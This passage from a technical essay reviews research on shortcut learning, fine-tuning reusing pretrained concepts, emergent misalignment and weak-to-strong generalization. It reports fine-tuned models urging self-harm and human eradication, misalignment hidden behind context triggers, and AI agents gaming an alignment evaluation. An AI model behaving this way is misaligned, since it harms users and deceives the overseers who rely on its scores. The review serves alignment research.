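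The easier the rule was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. Where the rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models followed it even when the two always occurred together, which is Case A with the strengths reversed. At the other extreme, a small network had to detect whether the first and last numbers in a sequence were equal, and the shortcut was the presence of the number 2. The network kept using the shortcut even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. Lovering and colleagues concluded that "one feature may hide the other", though they said their correlations don't establish a causal effect of extractability.

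A similar pattern appears when the training signal is a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, GPT-2 earned reward for writing positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text otherwise. As the target became harder to extract, the share of counterexamples needed to stop the model from following the shortcut rose from 1% to 5% and then 50%. In the task that needed 50%, the model also began to fail on prompts with the target. One explanation the paper gives is that, because the target had become rare, the model had learned to write negative text for every prompt.

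Description length depends on a feature's strength, but also on other obstacles, such as needing a non-linear readout to recover the feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied strength directly in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They embedded two hidden features in 100-dimensional inputs, amplified the shortcut by up to 64 times, and compared the trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. When both features predicted 90% of the labels, networks preferred the stronger one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. This bias grew with the number of layers. On bird photographs, a standard image network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising the bird.

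They also found that linear models are relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict the worked model, but the two mostly measure different things. In their data both features are noisy, so a single set of weights fits best, and a linear model reaches it whatever the features' strengths, just as Case B ends with no weight on the shortcut. Strength affects a linear model before it converges, or when two features are fully redundant. Their theorem on linear networks assumes very little noise, which makes the features almost fully redundant, and its solution weights each feature by the square of its strength. For strengths of 1 and 3, this gives the 10/90 split of Case A. Their bias test measures how rescaling a feature changes the pattern of the predictions, and in a linear network rescaling changes only their overall size.

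Hermann and colleagues derived a condition under which the bias favours the stronger of two features in networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (which output zero for negative inputs). The stronger feature's strength times its standardised distance between the classes has to be larger than the same product for the other feature. By this rule, the bias favours a shortcut that is right 80% of the time over a concept that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.5 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias.

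Shortcuts can also keep some influence after convergence. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) showed this for linear networks trained on clusters of points, most of which carry the shortcut, and it happens because the points within each cluster are spread out. If the cluster centres lie at a distance of 3 from the origin in perpendicular directions and each cluster has a variance of 1, a cluster holding 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.27 and one holding 2.5% gets 0.06. With no spread, both would get 0.33. In Case B, length likewise keeps some influence if the value concept is slightly unreliable. If the value concept matches 95% of the labels and its errors are independent of those of length, the best fit gives it a weight of 0.81 and length a permanent weight of 0.16. Using length as a second clue in this way is statistically correct, but it would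 still raise the score of a padded response.

### Depth

The worked model reads each feature through one weight. If the contribution has to pass through two weights in a row, $c_i = a_i u_i v_i$, and both start at the same small value, then

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = 2\,a_i\,c_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[x_i(y-f)\big]$$

Each concept's contribution now grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead compounds. With the strengths of Case A and starting weights of 0.01, the value concept ends with 0.15% of the credit instead of 10%. *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks* (2023) develops a theory of a related problem, where a network with several input streams relies too much on one of them.

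This lopsided split resembles simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use only the simplest of several features that would all work. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature predicted the labels equally well, yet networks stayed perfectly accurate when all the complex features were scrambled and fell to chance when the simple one was. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the effect and establishes it for networks with one hidden layer. These networks had no pretrained concepts to draw on. In a pretrained network, the value concept may be as simple to read as length, in which case the two would differ only in strength.

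### Features that change during training

Analyses often simplify the problem by holding the features fixed. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) also does this, by assuming that fine-tuning is small enough for the kernel description to hold. In longer training, the layers that compute a feature change along with the weights applied to it. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analysed a two-layer model in which both change and found that training reliably learns the intended features only when they are less noisy than the shortcut.

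The old link may not disappear either. In Case B, length ends with no credit because it adds nothing once the value concept fits every label. *Complexity Matters* (2024), however, found that networks formed separate subnetworks for the intended feature and the shortcut, and that the shortcut's subnetwork remained after the network fully learned the intended feature. Retraining the last layer on better data can stop the network from using the shortcut, but later training could make the network use it again.

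*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that a network's representations favour some features over others even after it has learned all of them, depending partly on how common each feature was and how early the network learned it. When researchers pretrained a network on the harder of two features, the gap in how strongly it represented them narrowed, according to *Representation biases* (2025). This gives the argument for reuse some support, because human text is full of moral judgement and pretraining on it might make the value concept strong. But the amount of text matters. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on sentences that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface pattern equally well, and only the versions pretrained on abundant data preferred the grammatical rule.

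A pretrained model also starts with predictions about the task, whereas the worked model starts with an output of zero. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a model fine-tuned on insecure code. The model can already write code, so that part of the task produces moderate gradients. Pretraining does not lead it to predict that every completion comes from someone hiding malicious behaviour, and the paper assumes that this mismatch produces larger gradients. If so, an unexpected feature could gain credit faster than its strength suggests. For a value concept, the effect might speed up or slow down this gain, depending on whether the rewarded answers are already likely under the pretrained model.

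### Exploration

The worked model uses fixed data, but in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own responses, so how often informative conflicts occur depends on its behaviour. A model that has learned to write long answers will rarely produce a short good one. If such conflicts fall from 20% of responses to 1%, the shortcut's lead in Case B lasts about 22 times as long, and if they vanish, the lead is permanent, as in Case A. The same mechanism can protect the value concept in Case C, as long as the model seldom writes answers that raters would like but that are bad for the user. If one such answer earns a high reward, similar answers become more likely, and the approval concept starts to gain credit faster.

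## Experiments on whether fine-tuning reuses existing structure

In the worked model, training changes only how strongly the output depends on features that pretraining built. Premise 2 similarly assumes that, in real networks, a small change to the weights is enough to link behaviour to an existing concept. Researchers have tested this mostly on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They restrict what training may change, then measure how much of the usual improvement remains.

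### Rank-one adapters

*LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares full fine-tuning with low-rank adapters of rank 1 to 512. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems by reinforcement learning, a rank-1 adapter matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning to within noise. They chose a Llama model because Qwen models were pretrained partly on data that improves maths performance, which would have made it harder to see what reinforcement learning added.

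Thinking Machines expected this result because rewards carry little information. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at one bit per attempt the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-one adapter on every matrix of this model has about 3 million trainable numbers, nearly ten times as many. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the information in an example answer grows with its length. On large datasets, the low-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning at first but then fell behind, and they fell behind sooner at lower ranks.

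Morris and colleagues found the same contrast with far fewer parameters. A Qwen model scored 91% on school maths problems when 13 parameters were trained with reinforcement learning, but only 83% when they were trained with supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84% respectively.

The improvement from training only a few parameters also depended on the starting model. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, training 196 parameters gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but gave Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a base model specialised in maths, only 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

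Morris and colleagues suggest that the weights already held the necessary knowledge and that fine-tuning only had to change the style, for example by making outputs longer. If so, the adapters reused existing structure, but that structure may have had more to do with writing at length than with reasoning.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result using imitation. For four pairs of base and RL-trained models, an adapter with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, trained on 100 problems, matched the RL-trained model's accuracy on two maths tests. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly changes which token is chosen at a few points where the model is uncertain, and the base model already has the reasoning patterns that follow from those choices.

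### Adding a fixed vector

Adding a fixed vector to the activations changes them by the same amount for every input, unlike a low-rank adapter, whose update depends on the activations even at rank one. If fixed vectors produce most of the improvement from fine-tuning, the rest of the network must already be able to do nearly all of the computation they trigger.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze four models and trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

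| Model | Before training | Fixed vectors | Rank-four adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |

The two scores near zero probably reflect the answer format as much as ability, because only correct answers inside a box earned a reward. Some of what these models learned through the vectors may therefore have been how to present an answer. Sinii and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that a vector can only amplify features the network already has.

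Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested when fixed vectors stop being enough. They trained vectors to imitate a teacher model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, using maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. One vector per layer recovered over 85% of the teacher's improvement on most tasks. When the teacher had been trained in some other way and its responses were less like the student's, the vectors did much worse, and in some settings they failed altogether. As the teacher's and student's responses grew less alike, full fine-tuning did best and low-rank adapters came second.

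The vectors also worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output. Cai and colleagues suggest this is because few layers remain to turn a fixed vector into an effect that suits the context. Results in the late layers improved when they let the vector's strength vary from token to token, which supports the view that the early vectors rely on computation in later layers.

For one small model, Cai and colleagues trained eight sets of vectors in turn, requiring each to be orthogonal to all earlier ones. The first set scored 67.5% on a science test and the eighth still scored 62.0%, so many different small changes can fit the same reward.

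Most of the effective vectors lay in directions along which the base model's activations vary little. This is consistent with the claim that gradient descent favours strong features, because a feature's strength matters when training learns to read it from the activations, and a fixed vector is added to the activations without reading anything from them.

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports that the same method works on image and video generators. On one video model, fixed vectors produced 112% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, compared with 70% for an adapter with the same number of parameters. When the researchers kept only the leading rank-one part of the adapters that reinforcement learning had produced for two image models, 43% and 63% of the improvement remained. A smaller solution was evidently available, but training had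 spread its solution over more dimensions.

### A direction that gains a new effect

These experiments show that reuse can be enough, whereas circuit studies look at what ordinary fine-tuning did. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". Their reasoning model was Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to reason like DeepSeek-R1.

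They ran the original Llama model over text that the reasoning model had written. They averaged its activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtracking step and subtracted its average activation elsewhere. The resulting direction came entirely from a model that doesn't backtrack, but adding it to the reasoning model's activations at layer 10 made the reasoning model backtrack far more often. It worked about as well as a direction computed from the reasoning model itself, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction had this effect on the original model.

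The base model therefore already represented something that precedes backtracking, and fine-tuning linked that representation to a new behaviour, which is the kind of change Premise 2 describes. The direction didn't work simply by making words like "wait" more likely, since it had no significant positive projection onto the output weights for those words.

Ward and colleagues studied one reasoning model and describe their result as an existence proof. The direction was often active when the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive, so the direction must be only one part of the mechanism. They also couldn't say what it represents in the base model.

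*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) models reasoning as a series of switches between a few internal states. At sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, models fine-tuned to reason had a richer organisation of these states than their base models. The paper concludes that fine-tuning reorganises processing globally. This needn't contradict Ward and colleagues, because new links between old representations could also change the order in which a network passes through its states. Transplanting the reasoning dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems, which suggests that the base models already had much of the necessary structure.

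### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as direct preference optimization left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix, and the changes were almost full-rank, unlike those made by a rank-one adapter.

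Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the starting model, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced nearly the same model, which scored 72.2% on a maths test, compared with 69.8% for the first. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. The researchers took this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a structure that reinforcement learning repeatedly uses.

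However, Shenfeld and colleagues attribute such results to bfloat16, a coarse number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that bfloat16 cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight itself. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008, so if each step moves the weight by 0.000001, nearly 80 steps in the same direction may pass before the recorded value changes. Reinforcement learning typically uses learning rates low enough to keep most updates below the limit.

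*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) supports this explanation. It found that plain gradient descent left many more weights unchanged than a version of Adam, which enlarges small updates. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same in the updates it measured, although the high-precision update can change nearly all of them.

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing tendency visible, since the weights that reinforcement learning changes overlap less than chance with those that carry the main directions of the pretrained matrices. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that different RL-trained models don't converge on shared directions in weight space, and that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. The lack of shared directions weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion of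 a common structure, but it is compatible with the overlap they found, because two runs can change many of the same weights and still move them in unrelated directions. The number of unchanged weights is therefore poor evidence for reuse, and the case for premise 2 depends on the adapters, the fixed vectors and the backtracking direction.

### Emergent misalignment

A small change can also link behaviour to a concept that nobody wanted the model to use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated human eradication. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on harmful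 data from one narrow domain changes behaviour broadly. Others have produced it with bad medical and financial advice, reinforcement learning that rewards cheating, and rank-one adapters.

One explanation is that the network reuses a general character. Human text includes the words of careless and malicious people, so a network that predicts it well should represent such people. Fine-tuning on insecure code could then make the malicious character more active in every conversation. Researchers at OpenAI found evidence for this with sparse autoencoders. They identified several features that seemed to represent misaligned characters, and the activation of a "toxic persona" feature best predicted emergent misalignment.

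The network could instead learn a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice, but only about money", but this can take a larger change to the weights. Suppose a general feature for malicious characters has strength 2, a narrow feature for bad financial advice has strength 1, and both fit all the training data. As in Case A, credit divides in proportion to the squares of the strengths, so the general feature gets 80% and the narrow one 20%. The weights on the two features are then 0.4 and 0.2, a distance of 0.45 from the start. Using the narrow feature alone would move the weights a distance of 1, and more if training had to build the feature first.

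On a medical question the narrow feature is inactive, but the general one still contributes 0.8 towards bad advice. Training doesn't correct this because all the examples are about money. If the developers added good answers on other subjects, only the narrow feature would fit all the data, and training would eventually remove the general one's contribution.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Soligo and colleagues that fits this calculation. General misalignment was much easier to reach than misalignment confined to one domain, as measured by efficiency and stability. This supports one claim in premise 3, that reusing a broad concept takes less change than building a new rule, although the broad concept in this case was a bad one.

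Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell, since a temporary increase can push the weights out of one solution and into another. No run achieved a meaningfully better alignment score with an equal or lower training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, and the runs may all have ended in the same region of weight space, so narrower solutions could still exist elsewhere.

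### Predicting where misalignment will appear

If fine-tuning reuses existing structure, a model's activations before fine-tuning should help predict which questions it will answer badly once misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 common user questions. They recorded the activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning, projected them onto 150 random directions, and fitted a linear model to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning. On held-out questions, the linear model explained 20–50% of the variation in scores, whether the activations came from the pretrained model or its instruction-tuned version.

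The pretrained network therefore influences how far misalignment spreads, but this doesn't show that misalignment spreads through a malicious character. Some questions make almost any model more likely to give a harmful answer, and the activations may just identify those questions. The alignment scores of the pretrained and misaligned models were correlated at about 0.3.

Their comparison of activations comes closer to identifying a mechanism. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on training and test questions in similar directions, and the shifts were more similar for test questions whose activations had overlapped with those of the training questions before fine-tuning. We would expect this from Ren and Sutherland's formula, because a gradient step on one prompt has more effect on another when the network processes the two similarly.

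Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and another on the most downvoted answers. Both models became broadly misaligned, although the downvoted answers had the larger effect. Popular chemistry answers shouldn't strengthen a malicious character, so part of the change may be the loss of earlier safety training. The model would then be returning to patterns from pretraining, which is also a kind of reuse, but one that doesn't depend on the meaning of the new data.

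### Response length and quick realignment

Some studies had found that a little good data could reverse emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, and trained either a single rank-one adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the network. To measure misalignment, they asked the model eight harmless questions, sampled 50 answers to each, and had another language model judge the answers.

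The first round of training, on risky advice, made the model misaligned. In the second round, 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even when training returned to risky advice. This looked like evidence that the network has a good character it can easily recover and then keep.

However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent ease of realignment largely disappeared, and a new round of risky advice could misalign the model again. Length had acted as a shortcut feature in data meant to demonstrate a change of character. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the adapter's weights turn sharply when misalignment appears. The weights sometimes turned sharply, but not when behaviour changed.

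Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is real but more brittle than earlier work implied. Their main results come from one base model and one dataset. They saw no strong signal on a standard benchmark of harmful requests, so misalignment on harmless questions didn't clearly carry over to harmful ones, as it should have if a single malicious character were active in every conversation.

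### Several kinds of misalignment

Domingues and colleagues measured the spread in more detail, with 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours such as deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and left out test items from the same domain as the training data. For each behaviour they compared its rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with its rate afterwards, $r'$:

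$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model shows the behaviour at every opportunity. The division makes the most difference for behaviours that were already common. A rise in deception from 60% to 77%, or 17 percentage points, gives a $\Delta$ of 0.425.

The average $\Delta$ was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and size didn't explain the differences. Ministral's scores on ability tests also fell by almost 7 percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect a loss of competence. Qwen3.8-27B processes text differently in 48 of its 64 layers, and the adapters didn't modify that part of those layers, so its result doesn't necessarily mean that its values are more robust. Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers for twelve of the datasets. These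 models showed almost no misalignment, so the prompts alone can't explain the effect. The popular chemistry answers that caused misalignment in Zhang and colleagues' study came from forum users, and their style may have differed more from what the model had learned to write.

Earlier studies usually reported one overall rate of misaligned answers to eight questions. This rate had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of the eight behaviours, but it often did not show which behaviours had changed. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an overall rate of zero in these models, yet raised discrimination by 0.18.

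If every dataset strengthened the same malicious character, the profiles should have similar shapes and differ mainly in size. The variation suggests that training on different data uses different concepts, or different mixtures of them. OpenAI's researchers had also noticed that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on wrong advice gave harmful recommendations. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the variation could come from chance in training. They also regard the cause as unresolved, because the rival explanations rest on different models and data.

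### Prompts that change what training teaches

The same answers can teach a model different things depending on the prompts they are paired with. Betley and colleagues also trained models on controls, including one in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class. Rao and colleagues note that models trained on matched controls did not develop the broad misalignment. A helpful character would also write insecure code when asked for it for a legitimate purpose, so the answers are no longer evidence of a malicious character.

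Inoculation prompting applies this idea on purpose. Developers who expect bad behaviour in their training data add an instruction to produce it, such as "write code with security holes", and remove the instruction after training. They hope the model will learn to behave that way only when instructed to.

The gradient gives one reason this could work. When a model gives a training answer with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's log-odds has size $1 - p$. Suppose a model writes insecure code 2% of the time normally and 90% of the time when instructed to. The gradient at the first step is then 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. To reach 99%, training has to raise the log-odds by 8.5 without the instruction but by only 2.4 with it. Because the model has less to learn with the instruction, training strengthens a general character less.

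The remaining change may also depend on the instruction. This is useful if the instruction never appears again, but similar wording in a user's prompt could bring the behaviour back. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that some interventions against emergent misalignment hide it instead of removing it. These models pass standard tests but misbehave when the context contains certain triggers. A developer who tests an inoculated model only on ordinary prompts could miss such behaviour.

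### Good and bad concepts within equal reach

A rank-one adapter is enough to improve a model's maths or to make it misaligned. Rao and colleagues found that the same adapter moved the model in both directions, and that the model could go back after they had matched the lengths. A value concept therefore has no advantage over a malicious character if both can be reached with an equally small change.

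Starting from a well-behaved model may still give the good concept some advantage. In Rao and colleagues' runs, the gradients were smaller during safe training than during risky training, and they suggest that the model might resist misalignment to some extent. But smaller gradients would be expected anyway, because safe answers were already more likely under the starting model. Their model had also been through alignment training before the experiment, and a network fresh from pretraining wouldn't have that advantage.

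Premise 2 has good support for skills that pretraining has largely supplied. The evidence on emergent misalignment also suggests that a broad existing concept can be easier to reach than a narrow new rule. Neither result shows that the value concept is easier to reach than other concepts in the same network. In these experiments, the outcome depended on the training data. Training on good answers left the control models almost unchanged, while training on bad answers to the same prompts made most of the models worse. With a reward signal, whether training reinforces good or bad answers depends on how well the labels separate them.

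## Whether imperfect labels select the concept behind them

A model trained on raters' flawed labels might learn the property the labels were meant to record, or it might learn to predict the labels, including their mistakes. To find out which, researchers need a task where they know the right answers and a supervisor whose mistakes they can count.

### A strong model trained on a weaker model's labels

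Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the first large test at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those labels alone. The small model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The researchers also trained the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do, and measured the performance gap recovered (PGR):

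$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Burns and colleagues' reason for expecting success closely resembles the argument for reuse. A model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked, so weak labels would only need to elicit this knowledge. They cite Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis and suggest that the model shouldn't have to change much to reach the intended concept.

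The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. In almost every setting the student did better than its supervisor, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Recovers more |
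| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the two models are close in size | Recovers less |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT responses | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Scales poorly |

The last row is the closest to training on human values, and it shows the worst result. That result is hard to interpret because the "correct" labels for this task were themselves human preferences. A student that judged what was good for the user would be scored as wrong wherever the raters had approved of something else.

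The concept may also have been too weak in the student. Burns and colleagues tested this by first training the student to predict the text of the responses, without telling it which ones the raters preferred. This raised the PGR by about 10–20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model got the same extra training. Pretraining may have had a similar effect on the language tasks, since web text probably contains many questions like those in the tests. Burns and colleagues warn that this could make their results too optimistic.

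### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained this way should reproduce the weak labels exactly and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students begin to move toward this: when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on preferences, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a real developer would not have. The rise and fall resembles Case C in the worked model, where training reaches the value concept early and later replaces it with approval.

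The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time. They can both be right on at most 70% of examples, so the student repeats the supervisor's mistake on at least 10%.

However, larger students repeated fewer of the mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, since the intended concept seems to have been easier to learn than the process that produced the labels. It may not carry over to human raters, because pretraining on human text teaches a network to predict people and their errors, while these students had not been pretrained to predict small language models. Burns and colleagues call this difference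 imitation saliency and expect future models to copy human supervisors more easily.

Burns and colleagues discouraged the student from copying its labels by adding a loss term that rewards confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases the student agreed more with the correct answers than with the labels it was trained on. The extra term slightly hurt smaller students, and no method in the paper worked in every setting. EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the set-up, tried several variations, and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a loss of this kind.

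Training on flawed labels can also make the intended concept easier to read from a model's activations, even if the output doesn't fully follow it. On a subset of the language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model's final activations, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. After Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels, new probes reached 78%. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened or rearranged the concept, rather than only attaching an output to a direction that was already complete.

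### How far pretraining explains the result

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. The ability to beat them appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining, and it correlated with the extent to which the model represented concepts as linear directions.

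Their mathematical model also explains why the improvement stops. Let $w$ be the student's direction and $v_*$ the direction of the true concept. If pretraining has placed $w$ close enough to $v_*$, the gradient of the loss on the weak labels satisfies

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu \|w - v_*\|^2 - \phi \|w - v_*\|$$

where $\mu$ measures the pull towards the truth and $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's errors can bend the gradient. The right-hand side is positive while the distance to $v_*$ exceeds $\phi/\mu$, so a small step brings the student closer to the truth. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\phi = 0.1$, this guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2. A better start gets the student into this region, but only a better supervisor makes $\phi$ smaller. In the same model, a student with random initial weights learns almost nothing, even from correct labels.

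A student can beat its supervisor for other reasons too. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier explanations based on the student's greater capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. It then shows that in linear regression a student can outperform its teacher without any of these advantages. A positive PGR is therefore not proof that the student found a concept its supervisor lacked. Yao and colleagues accept that the effect can occur without pretraining and argue only that pretraining is the main cause in language models.

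Later theory and experiments have largely confirmed the limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for the student and concludes that developers should avoid training it for too long. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), students trained on weak labels still do worse than models trained on correct labels. The paper proposes using a network's internal activations to decide which weak labels to trust.

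The largest reported improvement came from automated research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days refining four earlier methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 23%. A team of Claude agents then reached 97% after 800 combined hours of work. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the evaluation in ways it hadn't anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results disappeared in production. The 97% is weak evidence about what labels select by default, because the agents could repeatedly test methods against a score based on the right answers.

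### Reward models on unfamiliar questions

High accuracy on familiar examples doesn't show what a reward model has learned. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 pairs. In most pairs, the test data just differed greatly from the training data. LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, did well on many of these, and after training on Python problems it judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy. This seems to suggest that training had led the model to use a general concept of following instructions.

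Other pairs distinguished that concept from similar ones, and the models often failed on them. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction is to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often picked the answer that broke the instruction. They also picked accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. On average, larger models did no better on these tests.

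The models could learn the distinction easily, but the original labels hadn't led them to make it. When Clymer and colleagues trained them on a few hundred examples of the new kind, accuracy on most tests came close to 100%.

Pretraining seems to have influenced what the reward models learned instead. Clymer and colleagues compared each one with a rule that picks whichever response the pretrained model assigns a higher probability. LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%. Its design didn't require this, because its final layer started with random weights and could equally well have learned to score improbable text higher.

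Probability's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how often the two later made the same mistakes (a correlation of 0.2), so there is little support for the explanation that probability had served as a shortcut feature in training. Clymer and colleagues suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as the character of an agreeable person, are more prominent in the network, though they consider their evidence weak. If they are right, fine-tuning does reuse pretrained concepts, but it reuses the prominent ones rather than the intended one.

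They also tried methods that read a concept directly from the model's activations. The best of these beat ordinary fine-tuning on average over the 15 hardest pairs, but it was close to chance or worse on six of them.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama and Qwen reward models on one set of human preferences and used them to label data for students with about 8 billion parameters. The students then judged pairs from other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. Success on the original dataset often did not carry over. One Qwen student recovered over 1,500% of the performance gap on its own dataset, which was possible only because the gap was tiny, but did slightly worse than its supervisor on another.

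Le and colleagues then penalized changes in the student's final activations relative to those of the pretrained model. This gave the best or equal-best result in 41 of 60 comparisons, although one student still scored 2.6 percentage points below its supervisor on a new dataset. The improvement suggests that pretrained representations contain preference features that apply across datasets, and that ordinary training moves away from them more than it needs to. If gradient descent already found the solution with the smallest change in activations, penalizing that change would help little.

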